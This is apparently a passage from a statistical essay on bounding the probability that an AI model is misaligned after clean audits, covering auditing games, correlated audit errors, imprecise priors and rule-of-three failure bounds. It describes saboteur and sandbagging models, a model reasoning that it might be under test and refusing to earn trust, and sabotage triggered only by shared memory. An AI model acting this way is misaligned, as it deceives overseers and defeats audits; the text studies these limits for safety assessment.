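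That standard has to be the same for both rates. In the sabotage game, the auditor saw some red flags in the benign models, which a real audit would have followed up. If the auditor had needed less evidence to raise the alarm, those models might have failed. Requiring more evidence would reduce f but let more misaligned models pass. If an analyst takes m from a lenient experiment and f from a strict one, the resulting L won't describe any audit that has been run.

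### From planted flaws to natural ones

All these ranges allow for chance, but they assume that the misalignment a developer worries about is as easy to find as the planted kind. There are reasons to think it could be harder or easier to find.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal activity, whereas natural misalignment might be more diffuse. The saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues trained sometimes stated their intentions outright, and they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. If natural flaws are harder to find, the true miss rate could be above the top of the range.

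Planted flaws can also be harder to find, especially when a rival team designs them to be. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models could sandbag without writing out reasoning that an auditor might read. A model that learned to sandbag by accident might leave more traces. In the sabotage game, the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs stand out less. In these cases, the true miss rate could lie below the bottom of the range.

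AuditBench offers a rough guide to the size of this error, which no statistical formula gives. Changing only the training methods raised the average failure rate from 48.7% to 77.8%, which multiplies the odds of a miss by about 3.7. In the invented example, an error of that size would lower the central miss rate from 0.3 to 0.10 or raise it to 0.61.

Misalignment that appears only in rare situations is a harder case. In its most recent exercise of this kind, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs in code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same external memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, which the company's monitoring detects, even though the researchers had not trained the model to conceal it. Anthropic replied that the model would have done no harm in its current internal use, because that use doesn't create those conditions. Even if that is so, the audit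 passed a misaligned model.

The analyst should keep pervasive and narrow misalignment apart and use the trials that match the stated property, because a pooled detection rate partly measures which flaws researchers decided to plant. Adding this model to the three saboteurs and the four models from the realistic training study would give seven detections out of eight and raise the lower bound on detection to 47%. But the one miss came from a design that the researchers chose because it was hard to audit. If they had built five models like that and one saboteur, the same auditing methods might have had a far worse record.

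### Models that recognise a test

A misaligned model that recognises an audit can behave well until the audit ends. One of the saboteurs came close to doing this. In a simulated exchange, an employee demanded that it release another AI model without authorisation. In its written reasoning, the saboteur mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the situation was a test, in which case refusing might earn it trust and more freedom later. It then refused, so an auditor who saw only its actions would have recorded good behaviour.

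Test recognition raises m and leaves f roughly unchanged, because a sound model has nothing to hide. Let w be the probability that a misaligned model recognises the audit and behaves well throughout, and let m₀ be the miss rate when it doesn't. Then

m = w + (1 − w) × m₀

With the central m₀ of 0.3 from the invented example, a w of 0.25 raises the miss rate to 0.48, and a w of 0.57 raises it to 0.7. Auditing games rarely include this effect, so the analyst has to estimate w separately. Treutlein and colleagues, for example, defer studying saboteurs that notice synthetic tests and behave well in them.

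When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity that Mythos Preview associates with being tested, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but its tendencies towards deception and power-seeking changed little. This suggests a low w for the behaviours tested, though Anthropic has no direct evidence that the technique would expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. The company relies more on records of real internal use, where there is no test to recognise. Those records are less varied and less adversarial than an audit, so they can miss misbehaviour that occurs only in extreme situations.

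Experts can disagree about w even when they have seen the same results. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both found Claude Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model in a recent set of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. If awareness is the reason, the newer models' cleaner results are much weaker evidence about how they behave outside tests.

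### The range for L

L equals m/(1 − f), so it rises when either rate rises. Its lowest value comes from the lowest m and f, and its highest value from the highest. With the inputs of the invented example:

lowest L = 0.1/(1 − 0) = 0.10

highest L = 0.7/(1 − 0.10) = 0.78

A clean audit therefore divides the odds of misalignment by ten at best and lowers them by about a fifth at worst. The miss rate accounts for most of the difference, because raising f from 0 to 0.10 increases L by only 11%.

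Suppose the invented developer's evidence about misses is a game in which its auditors found all three planted models. The highest miss rate, 0.7, is then the exact upper bound for that result. It also allows for the possibility that the true rate is above the central estimate of 0.3, which could be because natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones, or because a little over half of misaligned models would recognise the test. The lowest miss rate is a judgement. Three successes are compatible with an m of zero, but a clean audit would then prove that a model is sound, and the model with the memory file is reason enough to reject that.

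The upper limit of 0.10 on the false-alarm rate f needs separate justification. If two sound models have been audited and both passed, f could still be as high as 0.84, and with m at 0.7 that would put L at about 4.4. The developer would have to audit 36 sound models without a false alarm to get the bound below 0.10. Otherwise it has to argue that its auditors report severe misalignment only after reproducing the behaviour and ruling out innocent explanations, and it must have measured the miss rate under the same rule.

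The range also assumes that the unfavorable values don't all occur together. If the true miss rate on planted models is 0.7 and natural flaws are harder to find by the factor of 3.7 from AuditBench, m rises to about 0.9. With f at 0.10, L is about 1. Readers who find that combination plausible would need to extend the range to 1, where the clean audit is no evidence.

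## Calculating the range after the audit, and how much of it comes from the prior

Once the analyst has a set of priors and bounds on the likelihood ratio, two calculations give the range for the residual misalignment probability. Solving Bayes' rule for r gives

r = L × p / (1 − p + L × p)

Raising p raises the prior odds, and raising L raises the factor that multiplies them, so r never falls when either goes up. The range of r therefore runs from its value at the lowest p and lowest L to its value at the highest p and highest L.

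In the invented example, the priors run from 0.1% to 30%. If the audit has exactly the central error rates, L is 0.316, and the odds after a clean result are

lowest: 0.001/0.999 × 0.316 = 0.000316, so r = 0.03%

highest: 0.30/0.70 × 0.316 = 0.135, so r = 0.135/1.135 = 11.9%

If the developer knows only that L is somewhere between 0.10 and 0.78, the range is wider:

lowest: 0.001/0.999 × 0.10 = 0.0001, so r = 0.01%

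highest: 0.30/0.70 × 0.78 = 0.333, so r = 0.333/1.333 = 25%

| Invented example | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Highest odds divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 0.1% | 30% | 428 |
| After a clean audit with L = 0.316 | 0.03% | 11.9% | 428 |
| After a clean audit with L from 0.10 to 0.78 | 0.01% | 25% | 3,330 |

Someone would reach 25% by believing both that misalignment is common and that the audit usually misses it, as people who expect models to hide their goals may well do. If instead the advisers with the highest priors trusted the audit most, the advisers' actual conclusions would range only from 0.08% to 4.1%. The analyst can find out which is the case by asking each adviser for both a prior and a miss rate.

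### Why a clean audit moves the range without narrowing it

The odds in the table's last column stay 428 times apart after an audit with a known L, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds of r = log L + log odds of p

Subtracting the lowest case from the highest then gives

width after the audit = width of the prior + width of the audit

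Here the "width" of a range is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of its highest value to its lowest, using odds for the prior and L for the audit. In the example, the highest prior odds are 428 times the lowest, so the prior's width is 2.63 powers of ten. If the audit's quality is known, L has a width of zero, and a clean result lowers the whole range of odds by half a power of ten without changing its width. Uncertainty about L can only add to the width.

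In percentage points, the same range narrows from 29.9 points (0.1% to 30%) to 11.9 points (0.03% to 11.9%). Both descriptions are correct because the clean result lowers every probability, and a given ratio between smaller probabilities corresponds to a smaller difference.

The narrowing has little to do with agreement, since an alarm from the same audit widens the range. An alarm multiplies the odds by (1 − m)/f, which is 0.7/0.05, or 14. The priors of 0.1% and 30% become 1.4% and 85.7%, a range of 84.3 points, while the odds are still 428 times apart.

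Which scale to use depends on the question. Percentage points suit questions about expected harm, because expected harm is proportional to the probability of misalignment. If deploying a misaligned model would cost $100 million, the advisers' estimates of the expected loss differ by $29.9 million before the clean audit and by $11.9 million after it. Their practical disagreement has shrunk, even though neither has learned anything that favours one prior over the other.

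### The prior's share of the width

Because the widths add, the analyst can calculate how much of the total comes from the prior and how much from the audit. In the example, the upper bound on L is 7.8 times the lower bound, which is a width of 0.89 powers of ten.

prior's share = 2.63 / (2.63 + 0.89) = 2.63 / 3.52 = 75%

Even if researchers ran enough auditing games to learn m and f exactly, they would remove only a quarter of the range's width, and the highest odds would still be 428 times the lowest.

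The prior's share can be high even when the audit is strong. Suppose a much better audit had an L of exactly 0.01. The prior's share would be 100%, because the audit would add no width, but the highest r would be only 0.43%. Many people who disagreed about the prior would find that reassuring.

The share also depends on the set of priors the analyst chose. With the contamination set that gives 3% nine tenths of the weight (2.7% to 12.7%), the share drops to 45%, even though the audit is the same. A developer could therefore make the prior look unimportant by choosing a narrow set.

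A fall in the prior's share isn't always good news either. Suppose the developer passes two audits, each with an L between 0.10 and 0.78, and their errors are independent. The prior's share falls to 60%, but only because the uncertainty about the audits has doubled. The top of the range for r falls from 25% to 20.6%, and the bottom falls tenfold to 0.001%. The share is informative only when read with the range and the set of priors used to calculate it.

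### Starting from complete ignorance

The vacuous prior, which includes every probability from 0 to 1, has an infinite width on the log-odds scale, so no audit with an L above 0 can make a difference to it. The proof takes one line. To end up at any chosen r between 0 and 1, start from

p = r / (r + L × (1 − r))

This p is always between 0 and 1, so it is in the set. With the central audit, for example, a prior of 76% leads to an r of 50%. Every possible r therefore comes from some prior in the set, so the range after the audit is still 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar proof and calls the problem "belief inertia".

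Testing more models doesn't necessarily help. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) studied sets of priors that are slightly less than vacuous in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*. Their example is a disease that affects an unknown proportion of a population. The set puts no limits on the probability that the next person is ill, but it limits some other probabilities, such as the chance that exactly one of the next two people is ill. If doctors can observe the disease directly, each person they see changes the range of probabilities that the next person is ill.

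Piatti and colleagues proved that if doctors rely on a test that sometimes errs in both directions, the probability that the next person is ill still ranges from 0 to 1, however many people take the test and however small the error rates are. This is because any series of results could occur even if everybody were ill, or if nobody were. The set contains priors arbitrarily close to certainty in either direction, so for any finite amount of data, some of them are strong enough to outweigh it.

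Audits resemble the medical test because nobody observes misalignment directly. Suppose ten of a developer's models all pass the central audit, and the audits err independently. Someone who was initially 99.999% sure that all ten were misaligned, and gave the remaining 0.001% to all ten being sound, would still think there was about a 50% chance that all ten were misaligned. Someone even more confident would have moved less. If auditors could see alignment directly, finding one sound model would disprove the belief that all ten were misaligned.

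Piatti and colleagues suggest excluding priors that are too close to certainty, and they report preliminary experiments in which this made learning possible. They concede that the cut-off is hard to justify, and for a single model it largely determines the upper bound after the audit. With priors from 0 to 99%, a clean central audit lowers the upper bound only to 96.9%, whereas with priors from 0 to 30% the upper bound falls to 11.9%. The lowest prior can stay at zero without affecting the upper bound, so a developer who wants an informative upper bound needs to defend only the highest prior.

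### Can ignorance be respected and still allow learning?

Philosophers disagree about whether belief inertia is a defect. James Joyce, who argues that beliefs should be no more precise than the evidence warrants, accepts belief inertia. He says that people who know nothing about a coin's bias also know nothing about how a series of tosses should change their opinion. He writes that "a prerequisite for learning is to have prior views" about what the data would mean.

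Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, replies that the problem extends beyond odd cases like the coin. Someone who includes every prior that the evidence permits must start with a probability range of 0 to 1 on nearly every question, and that range won't narrow unless the evidence logically settles the question. People can learn from inconclusive evidence, so Vallinder concludes that this strict form of the view is wrong.

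Vallinder also proved that cutting off extreme starting probabilities does not solve the coin problem. Even if every prior for heads lies between, say, 10% and 90%, the range after any number of tosses still includes everything between 10% and 90%, because the set still contains people whose opinions change arbitrarily slowly. The invented example has a similar weakness if somebody thinks the audit is worthless. Extending the range for L up to 1 gives an r between 0.01% and 30%, which contains the whole original range because the clean audit lowers the bottom and leaves the top unchanged.

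Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, therefore blames stubborn priors rather than extreme ones, and proposes limiting how stubborn a prior can be. In the coin example, one can measure stubbornness by the number of imaginary earlier tosses that a prior is worth. If no prior is worth more than two tosses, then after ten tails in a row the highest probability of heads on the next toss is 2/12, or 17%. Bradley thinks the limit depends on how much risk of error a person will accept. But this solution relies on seeing how the coin lands. The theorem about imperfect tests still applies to a set of priors limited in this way, so the limit isn't enough for audits.

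Another proposal is to discard any prior that made the observed evidence too improbable. With the central audit, the probability of a clean result is 0.95 − 0.65p, which falls from 95% for someone sure that the model is sound to 30% for someone sure that it is misaligned. Requiring at least a 50% chance of a clean result removes all priors above 69%, and the vacuous prior then yields a range of 0 to 42%. The 42% comes largely from the choice of 50% as the cut-off, since a cut-off of 30% would remove no priors and one above 95% would remove them all. Vallinder adds that under such a rule the order in which evidence arrives can affect the conclusion.

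A less drastic version keeps all the priors but gives each a weight that changes with the evidence. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) develops a theory with several levels of confidence, partly to deal with inertia. The weights allow learning, but somebody has to choose the initial ones, and people who disagree about the priors may disagree about those too.

Peter Walley's answer is the most useful for a developer. He called the vacuous model "trivial" and did not expect it to be much use in practice. A developer who claims complete ignorance about misalignment cannot also claim that a fallible audit has provided reassurance. To claim reassurance, the developer needs reasons other than the audit to rule out some high priors.

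### When either result makes the range wider

Uncertainty about the audit can cause a stranger problem. Suppose everyone in the invented example agrees that the prior is exactly 3% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, but nobody knows anything about the miss rate, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The probability of misalignment is then

after a clean result: 0.03m / (0.03m + 0.9215)

after an alarm: 0.03(1 − m) / (0.03(1 − m) + 0.0485)

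A clean result gives a range from 0 (if m is 0) to 3.2% (if m is 1). An alarm gives a range from 0 (if m is 1) to 38% (if m is 0). Everyone said 3% before the audit, and either result leaves them with a range that extends both below and above 3%.

Statisticians call this dilation. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes it as a uniform loss of precision. It conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is always worth having before a decision. A developer who cared only about keeping the range narrow would do better not to run the audit.

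The philosopher Roger White considers dilation a sign that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities. He argues that if people know any result will leave them with a wide range, they should already have that range. The usual reply is that the range doesn't show how each opinion within it changes. Someone who thinks the audit never misses goes from 3% to 0 after a clean result and to 38% after an alarm. Someone who thinks it misses everything goes from 3% to 3.2% after a clean result and to 0 after an alarm. Each person responds sensibly, and for each of them the average over the two results, weighted by how likely they think each result is, is still 3%. They started with the same probability but disagreed about what the audit's results would mean, so either result leaves them with different probabilities.

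A different updating rule can avoid the widening but may introduce a worse problem, an estimate that rises whatever the audit finds. One rule keeps only the miss rate that makes the observed result most probable. After a clean result that is m = 1, which gives 3.2%, and after an alarm it is m = 0, which gives 38%. Both are above 3%, so people using this rule would know in advance that the audit would raise their estimate. Gong and Meng call this "sure loss" in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), because an opponent could offer bets that someone using the rule would be certain to lose. They also describe the opposite of dilation, in which the range narrows whatever the result, so the added precision seems to come from the rule rather than the evidence.

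In the audit example, the modest assumption that the audit misses at most 95% of misaligned models prevents dilation. Above that miss rate, misaligned models would pass more often than sound ones, so a clean result would raise the probability of misalignment. If the developer can rule that out, the probability is 0 to 3% after a clean result and 3% to 38% after an alarm. These ranges are still wide, but a clean result can no longer raise the probability and an alarm can no longer lower it. The assumption needs evidence, because the sandbagging game at the UK AI Security Institute produced more alarms for sound models than for sandbagging ones.

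### Combining several audits

A developer that runs two audits can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the audits' errors are independent once the model's true state is fixed. Among misaligned models, those the first audit misses must be no more likely than the others to be missed by the second. Among sound models, those the first audit wrongly flags must be no more likely than the others to be wrongly flagged by the second. If these conditions hold, two clean central audits have a combined L of 0.316 × 0.316, or 0.10, and reduce a 3% prior to 0.31%.

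Medical statisticians have a formula for tests that fail together. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the probability that two tests both miss a disease, which in the notation used here is

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + c

The covariance c measures how much the two audits' misses coincide. It is zero if the audits are independent. If each audit misses 30% of misaligned models, the maximum is 0.21, reached when both miss exactly the same ones. The table assumes that false alarms coincide to the same degree as misses.

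| Correlation between the audits' errors | Joint miss rate | Combined L | r from a 3% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.31% |
| 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.50% |
| 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.21 | 0.65% |
| 1 (identical) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.97% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second audit misses 65% of the misaligned models that the first one missed, rather than 30%. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine. When two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among people the first has cleared.

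The error grows with the number of audits. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if they always coincide. Dung and Mai then examine specific techniques, mostly ways of training models rather than audits, and tentatively conclude that many of these techniques would fail under the same conditions.

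Audits share an obvious weakness if a model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose that one in ten misaligned models would behave well in any audit, and that each audit misses 30% of all misaligned models, including these. However many audits the developer runs, at least 10% of misaligned models will pass them all. After five clean audits, a 3% prior falls to 0.40%, whereas multiplying five likelihood ratios as if they were independent would give 0.01%. For a 30% prior, the figures are 5.3% and 0.13%. Wrongly assuming independence here makes r look about forty times smaller than it is. A model's training might also create a shared weakness, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that how well auditing tools worked varied greatly between training methods.

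Using different AI systems as auditors may not help much. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that mistakes are more similar among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

Looking inside the models doesn't remove shared errors either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims, and compared their written answers with readings of their internal activity. The internal readings reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1% because they were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the written answers. Judging claims is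 a much simpler task than auditing a model, so the 0.28 row in the table only illustrates the effect of a correlation of that size.

Dung and Mai argue that safety researchers should often prefer a technique that fails more often but in different circumstances. The invented example supports this. After one clean central audit, a second clean audit with the same 30% miss rate and a correlation of 0.5 lowers r to 0.65%. If the second audit is instead independent, with the same 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result lowers r to 0.51%, even though that audit misses half of all misaligned models.

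## Bounding a failure rate from repeated clean tests

Many audits consist of hundreds or thousands of separate test tasks. If the model misbehaves in none of them, the auditors learn something about how often it misbehaves, as well as whether it is misaligned. The failure rate, x, is the probability that the model misbehaves in the stated way on a random task. To extend the invented example, suppose the developer's audit included 1,000 independent tasks and the model sabotaged none of them.

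Whether a model is misaligned and how often it fails are separate unknowns. A misaligned model can have a failure rate near zero because it sabotages tasks only when a rare opportunity arises, and a model with no hidden goal might still delete the wrong files once in 500 tasks. The two unknowns are connected because a model with failure rate x passes n independent tasks with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which is the miss rate, m, if the model is misaligned. With 1,000 tasks, the example's central miss rate of 0.3 corresponds to a misaligned model that sabotages about one task in 830. The range from 0.1 to 0.7 corresponds to rates between about 1 in 435 and 1 in 2,800. A model that sabotages one task in 100,000 would pass all 1,000 tasks about 99% of the time.

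### Walley's imprecise beta model

A failure rate can take any value from 0 to 1, so a prior for it is a whole distribution. Walley's model uses beta distributions, which have the form

density of x ∝ x^(sμ − 1) × (1 − x)^(s(1 − μ) − 1)

Here μ is the rate that the analyst expects before testing, and s is the strength of that expectation, measured in imaginary earlier trials. After n real trials with k failures, the expected rate is

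(k + sμ) / (n + s)

Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, explain the posterior expectation as an average of the prior expectation μ, weighted by s, and the observed frequency k/n, weighted by n. The prior and the data count equally when n equals s.

Walley fixed s and allowed μ to be anything between 0 and 1. Before any trials, the expected rate can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, as with the vacuous prior. After n clean trials, k is 0 and the range is

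lowest (μ near 0): 0

highest (μ near 1): s / (n + s)

With s = 2 and n = 1,000, the highest expected failure rate is 2/1,002, or about 0.2%. The expected rate is also the probability of a failure on the next task, so the analyst can put that probability at no more than 0.2%.

The range can narrow because fixing s excludes stubborn priors, as in Bradley's coin example. Fixing s is a stronger assumption than it looks. With s = 2, every prior in the set gives at most a one-in-three chance that exactly one of the first two tasks fails. The analyst has in effect assumed that tasks tend to turn out alike, so early results are evidence about later ones.

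The analyst has to choose s, because the data can't determine it. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) reports that Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2. With s = 2, the set includes the uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. Troffaes and colleagues studied simultaneous failures of backup components and found values from 1 to 10 reasonable. After 1,000 clean trials, the top of the range is 0.1% with s = 1 and 1% with s = 10, so developers who report the range should also report s and why they chose it.

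### The rule of three

A better-known calculation needs no prior. It finds the failure rate at which n clean trials in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05, so x is about 3/n

This "rule of three" gives an upper limit of 0.3% for 1,000 clean trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI safety tests. If a model produces no harmful output on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials.

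Walley's 0.2% is the highest expected failure rate, while the rule of three's 0.3% is a 95% upper limit on the rate, so the lower figure is not a more optimistic result. With s = 2, the highest 95% limit from Walley's set of priors is about 0.47%, which is more cautious than the rule of three. The uniform prior alone gives almost exactly 0.3%.

The 95% in the rule of three means that a model with a failure rate above 0.3% would pass all 1,000 tasks less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% can be higher or lower than 95%, depending on how plausible higher rates were before the test.

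### Conservative Bayesian inference

People who assess safety-critical software often have some reason to trust it before testing, but rarely enough to justify a full prior distribution. Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to address this, initially for conventional systems such as nuclear protection software. The assessor states a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim being assessed.

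Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that this least favourable prior puts all its probability on just two rates. Suppose the assessor has confidence v that the rate is at most g, and wants to claim that it is at most a higher value, h. After n clean trials, Bayes' rule weights each possible rate by (1 − x)ⁿ, its chance of producing the clean run. Then

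confidence that x is at most h = A / (A + B)

where A is the total weight on rates up to h and B is the total weight on rates above h. The least favourable prior makes A as small as possible and B as large as possible.

- The probability v must lie at or below g. It adds least to A if it all sits at g, because g is the permitted rate least likely to produce a clean run.
- The remaining 1 − v must lie above g. Any of it between g and h would add to A, so all of it goes above h.
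- Above h, it adds most to B if it sits only just above h, because a model that barely violates the claim is the likeliest violator to pass.

The lowest possible confidence is therefore

v(1 − g)ⁿ / [v(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − v)(1 − h)ⁿ]

With v = 0.9, g = 1 in 10,000, h = 1 in 1,000 and n = 1,000, this is

0.9 × 0.905 / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 95.7%

The clean trials reduce the maximum probability that the claim is false from 10% to 4.3%. They multiply the corresponding odds by 0.368/0.905, or 0.41, which is the likelihood ratio L here. The result depends heavily on the initial 90% confidence in the claim, as repeating the calculation with other values shows.

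| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Lowest confidence that it is at most 1 in 1,000, after 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.5% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 71.1% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 95.7% | 830 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0 |

A strong prior belief reduces the testing needed to well below the 2,995 trials of the rule of three, and a weak one increases it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. The standard method requires 275 million fatality-free miles to show that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. That falls to 69 million if the assessor was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than humans, and rises to 476 million if the assessor was only 10% confident. No amount of fatality-free driving can show that the cars are more than a hundred times safer, because the assessor's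 stated belief allows the true rate to be exactly at that level.

The assessor still has to justify v. For a car, the confidence might come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, but a developer worried about hidden goals has no obvious equivalent. In the invented example, the prior for misalignment ranges from 0.1% to 30%. If "not misaligned" means sabotaging at most one task in 10,000, v ranges from 99.9% down to 70%. After 1,000 clean tasks, the probability that the sabotage rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 could be as high as 0.04% at one end of the range and 14.8% at the other. The odds at the two ends still differ by a factor of 428, as they did before testing, so conservative inference spares the developer from inventing the details of a prior but does not narrow the disagreement about misalignment.

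### No prior is cautious for every claim

In their November 2025 paper on collections of inference problems, Salako and Muhammad consider a different claim, that software will complete its next m tasks without failure. The least favourable prior again puts all its probability on single points, but the position of one of them depends on m and on how many tasks the software has already passed.

The invented example has 90% confidence in the goal, 1,000 clean tasks completed and 1,000 more to come. By their result, the probability of getting through the next 1,000 tasks without a failure is at least 88%. It is lowest when the remaining 10% of the prior probability is placed on a failure rate of about 1 in 1,220. A much higher rate would probably have shown up in testing, and a much lower one would cause few failures later.

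If an analyst reuses this "cautious" prior to check whether the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the result is 100%, because both of the prior's points satisfy the claim. The correct worst case is 95.7%. Salako and Muhammad conclude that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. The analyst has to find the least favourable prior again whenever any of these changes.

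The same paper shows that an apparently neutral prior can contain strong assumptions. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean tasks are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will be clean. If the assessor accepts only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three broad ranges of the failure rate, 46,861 clean tasks are needed. The tenfold difference comes from the uniform prior's shape within those ranges, which nobody had justified.

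If the invented model had sabotaged even one task, the argument would also have failed, because the 90% belief could no longer guarantee any chance of clean operation in future. That belief is consistent with a 90% probability that the failure rate is exactly zero, which the failure disproves, and a 10% probability that the rate is close to one. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence for a more detailed belief that gives some probability to rates that are low but not zero.

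### What the tests have to be like

Reliability engineers call the mix of tasks software is given in real use its operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability relative to this profile, so the same model can have different failure rates for different users. Kaur points out that, without an assumption linking the tests to deployment, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. All the failures could occur on tasks that the tests almost never include.

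The limit still holds for the part of deployment that the tests represent. If 1% of real tasks are unlike any that were tested, and the developer knows nothing about how the model handles them, the rule-of-three limit rises from 0.3% to 0.99 × 0.3% + 1%, or about 1.3%. The Anthropic model that inserted bugs only after several sessions with the same memory file would pass any number of single-session tests.

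The limit also applies only to the version of the model that the auditors tested. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles an updated car must drive after the old version has driven 69 million without a fatality. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed, partly because the assessor's 90% belief that the car met the safety goal applied only to the old version.

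Similar tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. If a developer generates 1,000 prompts from 40 templates, 25 from each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction that Kaur describes makes them equivalent to about 294 independent prompts. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of roughly 1% on the failure rate. When a tester adapts each prompt to the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined near-zero failure counts published by AI developers. It found that some came from repeated runs of one task, or from tasks with up to 30 attempts each, so an analyst can't simply use the total number of attempts as n.

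Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption when each task starts in a fresh session, but not for long-running agents whose earlier actions affect later ones. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated the worst-case confidence for an assessor who slightly doubts that trials are independent. This confidence rises at first as clean trials accumulate, then falls towards zero. Failures may come in clusters separated by long quiet periods, so a long clean run can be fairly likely even when the overall failure rate is too high.

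A model that recognises tests has a similar effect. Suppose that in the invented example a quarter of the models that violate the 1-in-1,000 claim would recognise every test and behave well. Replacing (1 − h)ⁿ with 0.25 + 0.75(1 − h)ⁿ in the formula lowers the confidence after 1,000 clean tasks from 95.7% to 93.9%. With more testing, the confidence peaks at 95.9% at about 3,300 tasks, then falls to 64% by 30,000. It falls because a model that doesn't recognise tests and fails on 1 in 10,000 tasks would probably have failed at least once by then, while one that recognises tests never would. If the developer could justify a 50% probability that the rate is exactly zero, the confidence would level off at about 95%. Clean tests still bound the rate of careless or impulsive sabotage, which doesn't depend on whether the model thinks it is being watched.

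Graders can also miss sabotage that did occur. This makes the imprecise beta model useless, because its range returns to 0 to 1 by Piatti and colleagues' theorem about imperfect tests. Conservative inference is affected much less, because the 90% belief excludes priors that put nearly all their weight on the model always committing sabotage. If graders independently miss 30% of sabotage, the worst-case confidence falls only from 95.7% to 94.4%.

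### Why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that some safety-critical systems need failure rates too low for testing alone to demonstrate. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, a target that Navaie (2026) cites in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. By the rule of three, demonstrating that target would take three billion failure-free flight-hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

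Widely used AI models can face a similar problem because even rare failures add up. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At the invented developer's limit of 1 in 1,000, a million tasks would include 1,000 acts of sabotage on average. Keeping the expected number below one would require a rate below one in a million, and by the rule of three, showing this takes about three million clean trials. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the rate was at most one in ten million would still need about 830,000 clean trials to be 95% confident that it was below one in a million. The first 1,000 trials would raise that confidence only from 90% to 90.01%, so almost all of the confidence at that point would come from the prior.

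Ordinary tests are much more useful for detecting common failures than rare ones. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in 100 tasks has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A model that fails once in 100,000 tasks still has a 37% chance of completing 100,000 trials without one.

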